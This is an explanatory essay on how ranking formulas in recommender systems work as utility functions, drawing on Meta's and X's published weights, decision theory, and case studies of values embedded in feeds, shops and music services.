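# Utility functions inside recommender and decision software, and how they shape users' preferences

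## Utility, expected value and how a ranking is made

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user, as a music service does when it picks the next song. Most give each candidate item a number, called the ranking score, and put the items with the highest scores first. The rule that produces the score works as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better by some standard. Software that compares courses of action can also use a utility function.

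Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) explained Facebook's ranking in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* through an imaginary user called Juan, who opens the app a day after his last visit. Since then, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, and another friend, Saanvi, has posted a video of her morning run. A Page he follows has posted an article on viewing the Milky Way, and a cooking group has posted four sourdough recipes.

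### From the open app to the finished feed

The software first gathers candidate posts. For Juan, these were everything his friends, Pages and groups had shared since his last login, older posts he had never scrolled down to, and posts he had already seen that his friends had since begun discussing. Each user had more than a thousand candidates, and a lightweight model cut them to about 500. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, gives the same figure and much the same sequence of steps.

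Choosing candidates is harder for a feed that draws on strangers' posts. Instagram's Explore page picks from billions of photos and videos, too many to examine individually each time a user opens it. Meta (2023) described a shortcut known as Two Towers. One neural network turns data about a user into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each item, and training brings the two lists close together when the user is likely to engage with the item. The system then looks up the items whose numbers are nearest the user's. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, also updated in June 2026, this stage fetches up to 1,500 items, and a first ranking that uses relatively little computation keeps 100. In the 2023 design, engineers trained the first ranker to predict which items the more computationally demanding final ranker would place highest, so the final score also influenced which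 items were cut early.

For each remaining item, a larger network then predicts how likely the user is to respond in particular ways. For Explore, these responses include liking, saving, commenting, following the author, viewing a post for more than five seconds and watching more than 95% of a video, but also abandoning a reel within three seconds or pressing "Not Interested". Ranking items by one predicted response can give a different order from ranking them by another. For example, Juan may be more likely to like Saanvi's video than the Milky Way article, but more likely to comment on the article.

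So the software has to combine them. Meta gave the formula for Explore, and its engineers labelled the result "Expected Value":

Score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(click) − w₃ × P(see less) + …

P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and w₁ is the weight that multiplies it. A response that suggests displeasure has a negative weight. X also ranks its For You feed by a weighted combination of predicted responses.

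The software sorts the items by score and then adjusts the list. On Instagram's Explore page, it may push down posts that look harmful or keep two posts by the same author apart. Facebook's last pass keeps a user from getting several videos in a row.

Juan's clicks, likes and comments are added to the data the networks use to learn what he is likely to do, and Meta could retrain Explore's models every hour. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations affect behaviour and that behaviour determines later recommendations. The weights, which set how much each response counts, change more slowly. Meta's engineers choose a goal metric, set limits on how far other metrics may fall, and let an automated search try out settings on live traffic, which sometimes takes more than a month.

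Newer systems combine some of these stages. A generative recommender gives each item a short code, and a language model generates the code of the item the user is likely to choose next. Most of these systems still compute a separate score. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the generative model passes a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to a downstream ranker. OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, can show its own top choices directly. In an online test, showing them directly kept time spent in the app about the same as with the older system (+0.01%), while having a second model score and select among the candidates raised it by 0.54%. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and their rankers at Yandex Music.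 The model still orders songs by a fixed weighted sum of predicted scores.

### Two posts, two sets of weights

This example uses invented numbers to show how probabilities and weights determine a ranking. Suppose a like has a fixed weight of 1, and the engineers are choosing between weights of 2 and 5 for a comment.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment has weight 2 | Score if a comment has weight 5 |
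|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saanvi's running video | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Milky Way article | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Juan sees the video first with the lower comment weight and the article first with the higher one, although his predicted behaviour is the same in both columns. The order flips once a comment is worth more than three and a third likes. Doubling the weights of both likes and comments would double every score and leave the order unchanged.

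Each score is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 50 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars. The prize already has a value in dollars, but somebody has to assign values to likes and comments, and it isn't obvious what would make one set of numbers right.

### What a utility number measures

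For a single chooser, decision theory starts from preference, a person's disposition to rank one option above another, such as a trip to Cardiff above a trip to Bangkok. (On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern in what people choose.) If a person can compare every pair in a finite set of options and the comparisons never run in a circle, we can assign the options numbers that match the ranking, though these numbers show only the order.

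When outcomes are uncertain, knowing their order of preference is not always enough to make a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella has utility 10, staying dry with one has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking it yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. The better choice changes even though the walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases. The same thing happened in Juan's feed, where both sets of weights put a comment above a like.

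Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to set the distances between the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the traveller is indifferent between the two. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75, and if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

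Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which this works for all of a person's choices between gambles. There are four:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
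- **Independence.** Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which of them is better.

A chooser whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, even without calculating it. The conditions fix the utility numbers except for their scale and zero point. They do not specify what the chooser must value, so a person who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners can meet them as well as a miser can.

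Real people often violate the independence condition. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out the best-known case in 1953. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but many of them also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars removed from both options, so by independence the preference should not change. No utility function fits both choices. Philosophers still disagree about whether the choices or the condition should be revised, but either way "Juan's utility function" is an idealised description of Juan's preferences.

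The numbers also can't be compared across people. Two travellers may both put Bangkok three quarters of the way up the scale, while one longs for Cardiff and the other finds all three cities dreary. A company that averages a measure of satisfaction over all its users assumes a common scale, which the theorem does not provide.

A ranking formula has the same form as expected utility but lacks this foundation. Meta's engineers tuned their weights towards a goal metric instead of deriving them from people's choices between gambles on posts, which raises the question of whose utility the formula could represent.

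### The user's utility, the operator's objective and the computed score

It helps to distinguish a recommender's score from the user's own utility, though textbook definitions tend to conflate them. *A Comprehensive Review of Recommender Systems* (2024) presents a recommender as a function that predicts the utility of an item for a user, as though the score were the user's own utility with some error added.

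The user's own utility is how good an item is by the user's standard. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a mathematical model of a platform with one user and two producers, takes an item's true value to be how the user would value it on reflection, as opposed to an immediate, automatic reaction. Reflection brings in values as well as preferences. A value, in the sense that matters for people, is a lasting standard by which a person or society judges what is worth wanting. Someone who values learning may still prefer a cat video tonight. (In "expected value" the word just means a number.)

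The operator's objective is what the organisation running the software wants from it. Lada and colleagues wrote that Facebook's objective was to create long-term value for people. They said that the company surveyed readers on whether a post was worth their time, and took account of which actions people rated as more meaningful. They also wrote of the need to define "an objective function for Juan", which Facebook would define. Yandex reported the success of its new music model as a 1.41% rise in active users. Such a rise may well mean that listeners are happier, but it measures use, and people can use a thing more without being better off.

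The software sorts items by the computed score, which in most feeds consists largely of predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, purchases and viewing time, so it includes Juan's comment on the Milky Way article but not his quiet pleasure in reading it. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) write in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that operators pick these behaviours because they think they correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Reading time, for example, is an imperfect proxy for interest, because if older people read more slowly, it will overstate how satisfied they are.

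A score can also include things that have no bearing on the user's utility. *TwERC* (2023) describes how Twitter's advertising system sorted ads by "predicted utilities" that combined the likelihood of engagement with the advertiser's bid. An ad could rank higher because the advertiser bid more, whatever the person seeing it thought. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) re-ranks Amazon products using a number between 0 and 1, where 0 orders them by predicted engagement alone and 1 by carbon footprint alone. Many shoppers might welcome a value in between, but whoever chooses it is making a judgment about the climate that a given shopper may not share.

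Even a score based only on Juan's predicted behaviour can differ from his utility. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) that people reply because a post made them angry, click to find out what a vague headline refers to, and watch out of temptation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds the same problem in a deliberately simplified mathematical model, where the recommendations that maximise engagement differ from those that maximise the user's utility. In that model, another way of choosing recommendations came close to the best possible result for both engagement and utility. It is harder to know whether this would work as well on a real platform, because operators can count clicks but seldom measure utility.

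This account assumes that Juan's preferences already exist and only need to be measured better. The feedback loop gives some reason to doubt that, since tomorrow's predictions depend on how he responds to what the software showed him today. This raises the questions of what these functions value and how acting on them affects people.

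## Reading a ranking formula as a utility function

X's For You feed is a good place to see what a ranking formula rewards, because the company has published the weights. X, formerly Twitter, had released ranking code in 2023 and again earlier in 2026, but the May 2026 version gave the formula without the weights. On 13 August 2026 it added the weights in use, along with much of the surrounding software. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, expected people to be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was releasing, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

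### The formula and its weights

Phoenix, X's ranking model, predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of a long list of actions on a post, from liking it to reporting it. X combines the predictions like this:

Final score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

This is a weighted sum like Meta's, where Σ means addition. Phoenix scores each post separately, so its predictions for one post don't depend on the other candidate posts. Utility numbers normally work this way too, so adding Lisbon to a list of destinations doesn't change the utility of a trip to Bangkok.

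*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights from the August release, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same figures for the four positive weights below.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 |
| Copy the post's link | 20 | 40 |
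| Tap "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Report the post | −234 | −468 |

Other weights include 4 for following the author, 5 for sending the post by direct message, 0.05 for opening a photo, −31.2 for blocking the author and −58.8 for muting the author. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, each predicted second of viewing time adds 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. The viewing-time term fits the formula even though it isn't based on a probability, because an expected number of seconds times a value per second is also an expected value.

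X has kept changing the weights. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of "Not interested" fell from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 at the start of December. Mick is a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, and is the only source here for the later figures. By December X had also raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708 and cut that of a click on the post from 0.4 to 0.274, while copying a link, blocking, muting and reporting kept their August weights.

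Mick presents the December change as a heavier penalty for "Not interested", which is true relative to a report or a copied link. Relative to a like, the penalty has shrunk since August, from 86.4 likes to 78.7, because X raised the weight of a like by a larger percentage. The penalty for a report has fallen from 468 likes to about 330. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a change in one weight can't be interpreted without looking at the others.

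The 2023 weights differ more. Twitter's first published set gave a like more weight than a repost. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the engineers soon replaced it, explaining that it dated from the Jack Dorsey era. The new set gave a like 0.5 and a repost 1, the same as in August 2026. But helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, recalls that a report had a weight of about −369, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with had +75, equal to 150 likes. In August 2026, the largest positive weight among common actions was 20, for copying a link.

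That fits a remark by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes him confirming that the feed once favoured replies and adding that this "is no longer true". The weights alone aren't enough to tell whether he is right. A reply still had ten times the weight of a like in August, but how far that favours replies depends on how often people reply.

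### Two posts and one changed weight

Suppose X is ranking two posts for one viewer: a recipe (post A) and an argument about cycle lanes (post B). The probabilities are invented, the weights are from August 2026, and the example includes only four actions.

| Action | Weight | P for post A | Adds to A | P for post B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
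| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.03 | 0.1500 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.0400 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0.0004 | −0.0936 |
| **Score** | | | **0.1166** | | **0.0964** |

The recipe ranks first. The viewer is three times as likely to reply to the argument as to the recipe, but also four times as likely to report it, and less likely to like it or copy its link. Together, the last three differences lower the argument's score by more than the difference in replies raises it.

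Suppose X halves the report weight to −117. The recipe's score rises to 0.1283 and the argument's to 0.1432, so the argument ranks first. The order flips once the report weight is closer to zero than about −167. As in Juan's feed, the predictions stay the same and only the values change.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, many people concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers on release day that "One report can destroy your entire post." Hutchinson's summary also gave some of the weights as points "per action", which encourages the same mistake.

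X's developers added an explanation to the code on 14 August. The weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will take an action, and the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. As Antipov relays the explanation, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth that of a like, so for every 0.5 that predicted likes add to an average post's score, predicted reports subtract less than 0.234.

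The 468 is meaningful as an exchange rate between the probabilities of a report and a like. If a viewer's chance of reporting a post goes up by one in a thousand, the chance of a like has to go up by 46.8 percentage points to keep the score the same. In the example, the argument's chance of a report is three in 10,000 higher than the recipe's, which lowers its score as much as a 14-percentage-point drop in the chance of a like would. That is a large penalty, but it affects the post's ranking only in this viewer's feed.

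Past reports can still affect ranking indirectly, since Phoenix learns from them. According to X's comments in the code, a report has this effect only if the user saw the post in their home feed, and it mainly changes recommendations to people who behave like that user. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. JOPR cautions, however, that coordinated reports might also affect moderation or safety systems outside the formula.

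### When a score counts as an expected utility

Any fixed weighted sum of probabilities meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions if we treat each post as a gamble over the viewer's possible responses. X's formula would meet them even if it gave reports a weight of +234, so its resemblance to expected utility is weak evidence that it measures anything worth having.

For the score to be an expected utility in a fuller sense, more has to be true:

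- The weights express how good or bad each response is, by somebody's standard.
- The value of several responses together equals the sum of their separate values.
- The predicted probabilities match how often people actually respond.
- The order of the feed follows the score.

Adding up the expected values is correct even when responses tend to occur together, because the expected value of a total is always the total of the expected values. But the formula gives each response a fixed value, whatever else the viewer does. A reply adds 5 points whether the viewer also likes the post or reports it, though someone might reasonably consider a reply with a like a conversation and a reply with a report a quarrel. X's May description names 15 actions, which can combine in 32,768 ways, and a weighted sum values all of those combinations using only 15 weights.

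X has dealt with some of this by distinguishing between kinds of replies. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. Mick also describes labels that X added in November for posts written to attract replies. These labels remove predicted replies from the score, so if the cycle-lane argument had one, its score would fall by 0.15 to −0.0536. Mick couldn't confirm that the last switch for these labels was on. Even if it wasn't, both changes fit the expected-utility reading well, because each assigns different values to two outcomes that the formula used to treat alike.

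### Judgments of worth or corrections for rarity

Twitter's 2023 documentation, quoted in ernests's *Engagement Weight Calculator*, says the engineers first set the weights so that each action contributed a nearly equal amount to the average score. Since then, they wrote, "we have periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics." JOPR found that the August 2026 code also gives the frequency of actions as one reason for its weights. The weight of −234 for a report therefore may not reflect how bad X considers a report to be.

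This matters because an expected value already takes rarity into account. A rare harm should pull a score down less than an equally bad common one, and multiplying by the probability does exactly that. A weight that corrects for rarity undoes it. Suppose the engineers divide the value they place on each action, v, by that action's average probability, p̄. The score becomes:

Score = Σ vᵢ × P(actionᵢ) / p̄ᵢ

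In that case, the software adds up how unusual each predicted response is. A post that is twice as likely as average to be reported has its score lowered by the same amount whether reports are common or very rare.

The current weights are not pure corrections of this kind. If people like 5% of the posts they see and report 0.005%, a report would need a weight of −500 to balance a like at 0.5. X's weight of −234 is less than half that size. The weights also don't look like a considered scale of harm. Muting an author has a weight of −58.8 and blocking one only −31.2, though blocking is more drastic. Rarity would explain this if people mute less often than they block, but tuning might also explain it.

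The later revisions look like tuning. The first two changes to "Not interested" were increases of exactly 10%, and the December change was an increase of 5%. A new count of how often people tap the button would be unlikely to produce a 10% increase twice in a row. Someone seems to have been adjusting the value and watching the results, much as Meta's engineers do.

So the weights are probably a mixture, and nobody outside X can separate the parts. Their origin makes no difference to the person reading the feed, since the software weighs reports against likes the same way regardless. We can therefore use the weights to work out how the feed trades one outcome against another, as an economist might infer a shopper's priorities from receipts. But the ratio isn't evidence that anyone at X thinks a report is 468 times as bad as a like is good.

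### What happens after the sum

X adjusts the score before ordering the feed. JOPR describes five adjustments, some of which fit an expected-value sum better than others.

A floor squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero. The bad posts stay in the same order and below all the others, so the feed's preference order doesn't change. The floor also keeps bad posts from moving up when the software later multiplies some scores by fractions. Without it, a score of −0.2 multiplied by 0.75 would rise to −0.15.

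The 0.75 is a discount on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and on replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. If the recipe came from a stranger and the cycle-lane argument from someone the viewer follows, the recipe's score would drop from 0.1166 to about 0.0875 and the argument would come first at 0.0964. In effect, X uses a second set of weights for strangers, with a like at 0.375 and a report at −175.5. The score is still an expected value, but it is hard to see why reporting a stranger's post should count as less bad than reporting a friend's. The discount makes more sense as a preference for familiar accounts than as a judgment about each response.

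Repeated authors are a harder case, because a post's value then depends on what else is in the feed, and no fixed number attached to the post can express that. An author's first post in the feed keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. This is reasonable, since a fourth post from the same person is usually less welcome than the first. The variety step also makes a post's value depend on the rest of the feed, because it weighs high scores against similarity across sets of posts. Its setting is 0.65, on a scale where 1 would let the score dominate.

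Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows an outcome to be a whole feed rather than a single post, so we could give the feed a utility that falls as its posts become more alike. The score of an individual post would then be one input to the utility function rather than the function itself.

The help for small accounts doesn't fit even this version, at least if the utility is supposed to be the viewer's. X can lift one post to around 15th or 16th place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. The viewer may gain nothing from this, but the author gains an audience and X learns how people respond to the post, which may improve later feeds. To count those benefits, the formula would need terms for other people and for the future.

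Some rules allow no trade-offs. For people who don't follow the author, X removes certain posts that a spam classifier flags, however many likes Phoenix predicts. In an expected-value sum, enough predicted likes could outweigh any fixed chance that a post is spam. After ranking, the software also moves posts so that advertisements appear beside suitable material, which serves the advertiser.

Twitter's 2023 system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, regardless of how the viewer would respond. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* against reading this as two to four times the reach, because the score only sets the order of posts, and their audience then depends on how people react. In *Twitter Algorithm Review*, pashanomics noticed that the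 lighter model, which narrowed down the candidate posts, seemed to weight likes, reposts and replies in different ratios from the heavier model, which ranked the remaining posts, and concluded that there was no consistent utility function to optimise for.

### How accurate the probabilities have to be

The sum is a real expected value only if the probabilities are right in absolute terms. Among posts to which Phoenix assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report, about one viewing in a thousand should lead to a report. Statisticians call this calibration. A model can rank posts correctly by how likely they are to draw a report and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every probability is twice what it should be.

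The formula gives the rarest actions the largest weights, so small errors in predicting them can change a post's score substantially. In the two-post example, the argument has a predicted report probability of 0.0004. If the true figure is 0.0003, its score should be 0.1198 instead of 0.0964, and it should rank above the recipe. An error of one in 10,000 has therefore reversed the order. Such an error is also hard to detect. Distinguishing three reports per 10,000 viewings from four with any confidence takes well over 100,000 comparable viewings, and each Phoenix prediction is for one person and one post.

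Prediction errors that all run in the same direction are also hard to distinguish from a difference in values. If Phoenix mistakenly doubled every report probability, the feed would look the same as if the predictions were right and the report weight were −468. Engineers who tune the weights on live traffic may correct for such an error without noticing it. Retraining Phoenix could also change how much reports count in practice while the published weight stayed at −234.

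X retrains and replaces its models. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that Musk, X's owner, had outlined new models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post. X had not explained how much the new models would influence the ranking. Outsiders can't measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities because they would need the live model and a record of how people responded.

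### What publication leaves hidden

Each score combines predictions with weights. Phoenix learned to make the predictions from records of what people did, so no one at X decided, for example, that a particular viewer has a 3% chance of replying to a post about cycle lanes. People at X chose the weights, or at least the metrics and the method for tuning them. The August release made the weights public but left out the live Phoenix model's trained parameters.

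Ranking posts by those numbers can favour one political side even if nobody wrote that preference into the formula. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions, so a model that learns from reactions will favour them. The comment does not test this possible mechanism, but an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), suggests that the feed may move political opinions in a conservative direction. Readers could not detect such a slant from the weights, because a like has the same weight whoever wrote the post.

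*What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists other gaps. X withheld the instructions it gives to Grox, its post-classification system, as well as the advertising auction and the way it assembles each user's history. It also blanked out several cutoffs for deciding when a post is severe enough to restrict. These cutoffs are value judgments as much as the weights are, because each one sets how sure the software must be before it hides something.

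The public code may also differ from the code that runs. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Coleman's stated purpose was to let people audit and criticise the ranking, and that some researchers looked at it before the release. Several Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X can compare the published program with X's actual feed. Musk had promised in July to invite outside reviewers to make that comparison, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a review could establish that X really uses −234, but not why X chose that number or whose interests it was meant to serve.

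## How values enter ranking and decision software

X's feed gives a predicted report 468 times the weight of a predicted like, even if nobody at X thinks that ratio is right. The ratio is an embedded value, a judgment of what matters that a system's design puts into effect, whether or not anyone stated it. We can find such values by holding the data and predictions fixed and checking which outcomes the software would put first, and how much of one it takes to outweigh another. These values may differ from what the designers intended, and they are easy to confuse with bias in the data or with side effects.

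### Intentions, biases and side effects

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that physical things can settle political questions. His best-known example was the low bridges over the parkways to Long Island's beaches, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly kept low to block buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Joerges replied in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story is false, and the authorities banned buses from the parkways anyway. A weaker version of the argument survives, since a nine-foot bridge stops a twelve-foot bus whatever its builder intended.

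It is more practical to judge which values a ranking formula embodies by what it does than by what its engineers intended, because outsiders rarely know those intentions and the engineers may not have agreed among themselves. Some philosophers say that an artefact embodies a value only if its designers intended it to. On this view, a sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does prevent them. Intention is a workable test for dikes because their purpose is obvious.

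Ranking software can also fail to do what its designers intended. Facebook used to halve the scores of posts that its software judged harmful, which should have pushed them far down the feed. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that a company data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and a post with that score would still rank at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

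Bias is a narrower idea. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the word only for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. Their paper opens with a dispute from the 1980s, when rival airlines complained that the booking systems run by American and United listed flights in a biased order. Such bias can come from society, from technical limits, or from people using a system in circumstances its designers did not foresee.

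A value embedded in software differs from a bias, because the value may be fair and the bias may not express anyone's judgment. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, so it could acquire this bias without anyone at Amazon believing that men make better engineers. Amazon did make a judgment when it chose to assess new applicants by patterns in old applications. Better data might have removed the bias without changing that judgment.

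A side effect is something the software causes without taking it into account. If a delivery firm's route planner sends vans past a school, the children breathe more exhaust, but the planner would choose the same route even if the exhaust were twice as bad. But once the firm knows about the exhaust and could include it in the calculation, leaving it out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

### A shop that ranks by profit

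Suppose an online shop ranks products by the probability of a purchase times the profit on it. A shopper has a 5% chance of buying a brass lamp, which earns the shop $10, and an 8% chance of buying a paper lamp, which earns $5. The expected profit is $0.50 for the brass lamp and $0.40 for the paper lamp, so the shop ranks the brass lamp first, although the shopper is more likely to buy the paper lamp.

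The shop could reverse the order in several ways. For the third row below, suppose buyers return 30% of brass lamps and 5% of paper ones, and a return wipes out the profit. For the fourth, suppose returns don't matter, but buyers of the paper lamp are ten percentage points more likely to come back to the shop, and each one who does is worth another $20.

| What the shop counts | Brass lamp | Paper lamp | First |
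|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on the sale | 0.50 | 0.40 | Brass |
| Purchases only | 0.05 | 0.08 | Paper |
| Profit after returns | 0.35 | 0.38 | Paper |
| Profit on the sale and on later visits | 0.50 | 0.56 | Paper |

The first two rows differ in their weights. Multiplying by profit makes one brass-lamp sale worth two paper-lamp sales. The third row differs in which outcomes the software predicts, because a shop can't count returns it doesn't predict. Whatever the formula leaves out, such as how long a lamp lasts or who made it, affects the order only if it changes purchases or profits.

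The fourth row has a longer time horizon, which is how far ahead a system counts the results of its present choice. A myopic system counts only the next response. The shop's only goal is money in both the first row and the fourth, but the order changes. A longer horizon can therefore help shoppers even if the shop has no particular concern for them. It can just as easily hurt them, for instance if the most profitable customers in the long run are those who can't stop buying.

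Like X's rule against suspected spam, a filter that removes every lamp without a safety certificate allows no trade-offs. If a shop instead subtracted points for a missing certificate, a large enough profit margin could offset the penalty.

Values also enter through the test that decides whether a change goes live. The shop might try the fourth ranking on a tenth of its customers for two weeks and adopt it only if profit rises. The later visits that the formula counts may not happen within two weeks, so the test could reject a ranking that earns more over a year. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes "guardrails", which resemble the limits Meta sets when tuning its weights and can protect a value that is not in the score.

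Ranking directly for profit is most developed in online shopping, according to the same study. A subscription service earns nothing extra when somebody plays one more song, so its engineers have to choose a measure of what keeps people subscribing.

### Songs, skips and paid promotion

A music service can score a song by taking the probability that the listener will play it to the end and subtracting a multiple of the probability that they will skip it. Suppose a mild acoustic song has a 55% chance of a full play and a 10% chance of a skip (otherwise the listener stops the music), while a loud new single has chances of 70% and 30%. If a skip counts as much as a full play, the acoustic song scores higher, 0.45 to 0.40. If a skip counts half as much, the single scores higher, 0.55 to 0.50. The weight on skips therefore determines how far the service will risk annoying listeners to play them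 something they may prefer.

Money can have the same effect. Through Spotify's Discovery Mode, artists and labels choose songs for Spotify to favour in settings such as radio and autoplay. They pay nothing in advance but give up 30% of their recording royalties on the resulting plays in those settings. Spotify says the choice adds a signal that makes a recommendation more likely but does not guarantee it, and has not published the size of the boost. In the example, a 20% boost would raise the single's score from 0.40 to 0.48, ahead of the mild song, with the skip weight unchanged.

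The score still includes the listener's predicted reaction, so a promoted song that everybody skips will not be recommended much. But two songs that a listener would enjoy equally can rank differently because one artist accepted a lower royalty. An artist may reasonably see this as an inexpensive way to find an audience, and a listener may not mind. The ranking nonetheless combines the artist's willingness to take less money with the listener's enjoyment in a single score, and Spotify decides how much weight each gets.

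### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. The company responded in January 2018 by changing its News Feed. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed.

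Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be more valuable. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal memos: fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The two motives are compatible, and one employee gave both in a training video, mentioning an "ethical duty" and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

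Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, while a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that replying to an event invitation earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

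A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. A five-word comment from a stranger was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as 18 likes from fellow group members, whether it was an insult or a condolence.

Facebook's team had a little over a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments, in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result. Like X's weights, these therefore mixed what people said they cared about with what kept them posting. Many respondents put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added still earned 30 points.

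The change had some of the effects Facebook wanted. Comments fell more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts now did best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

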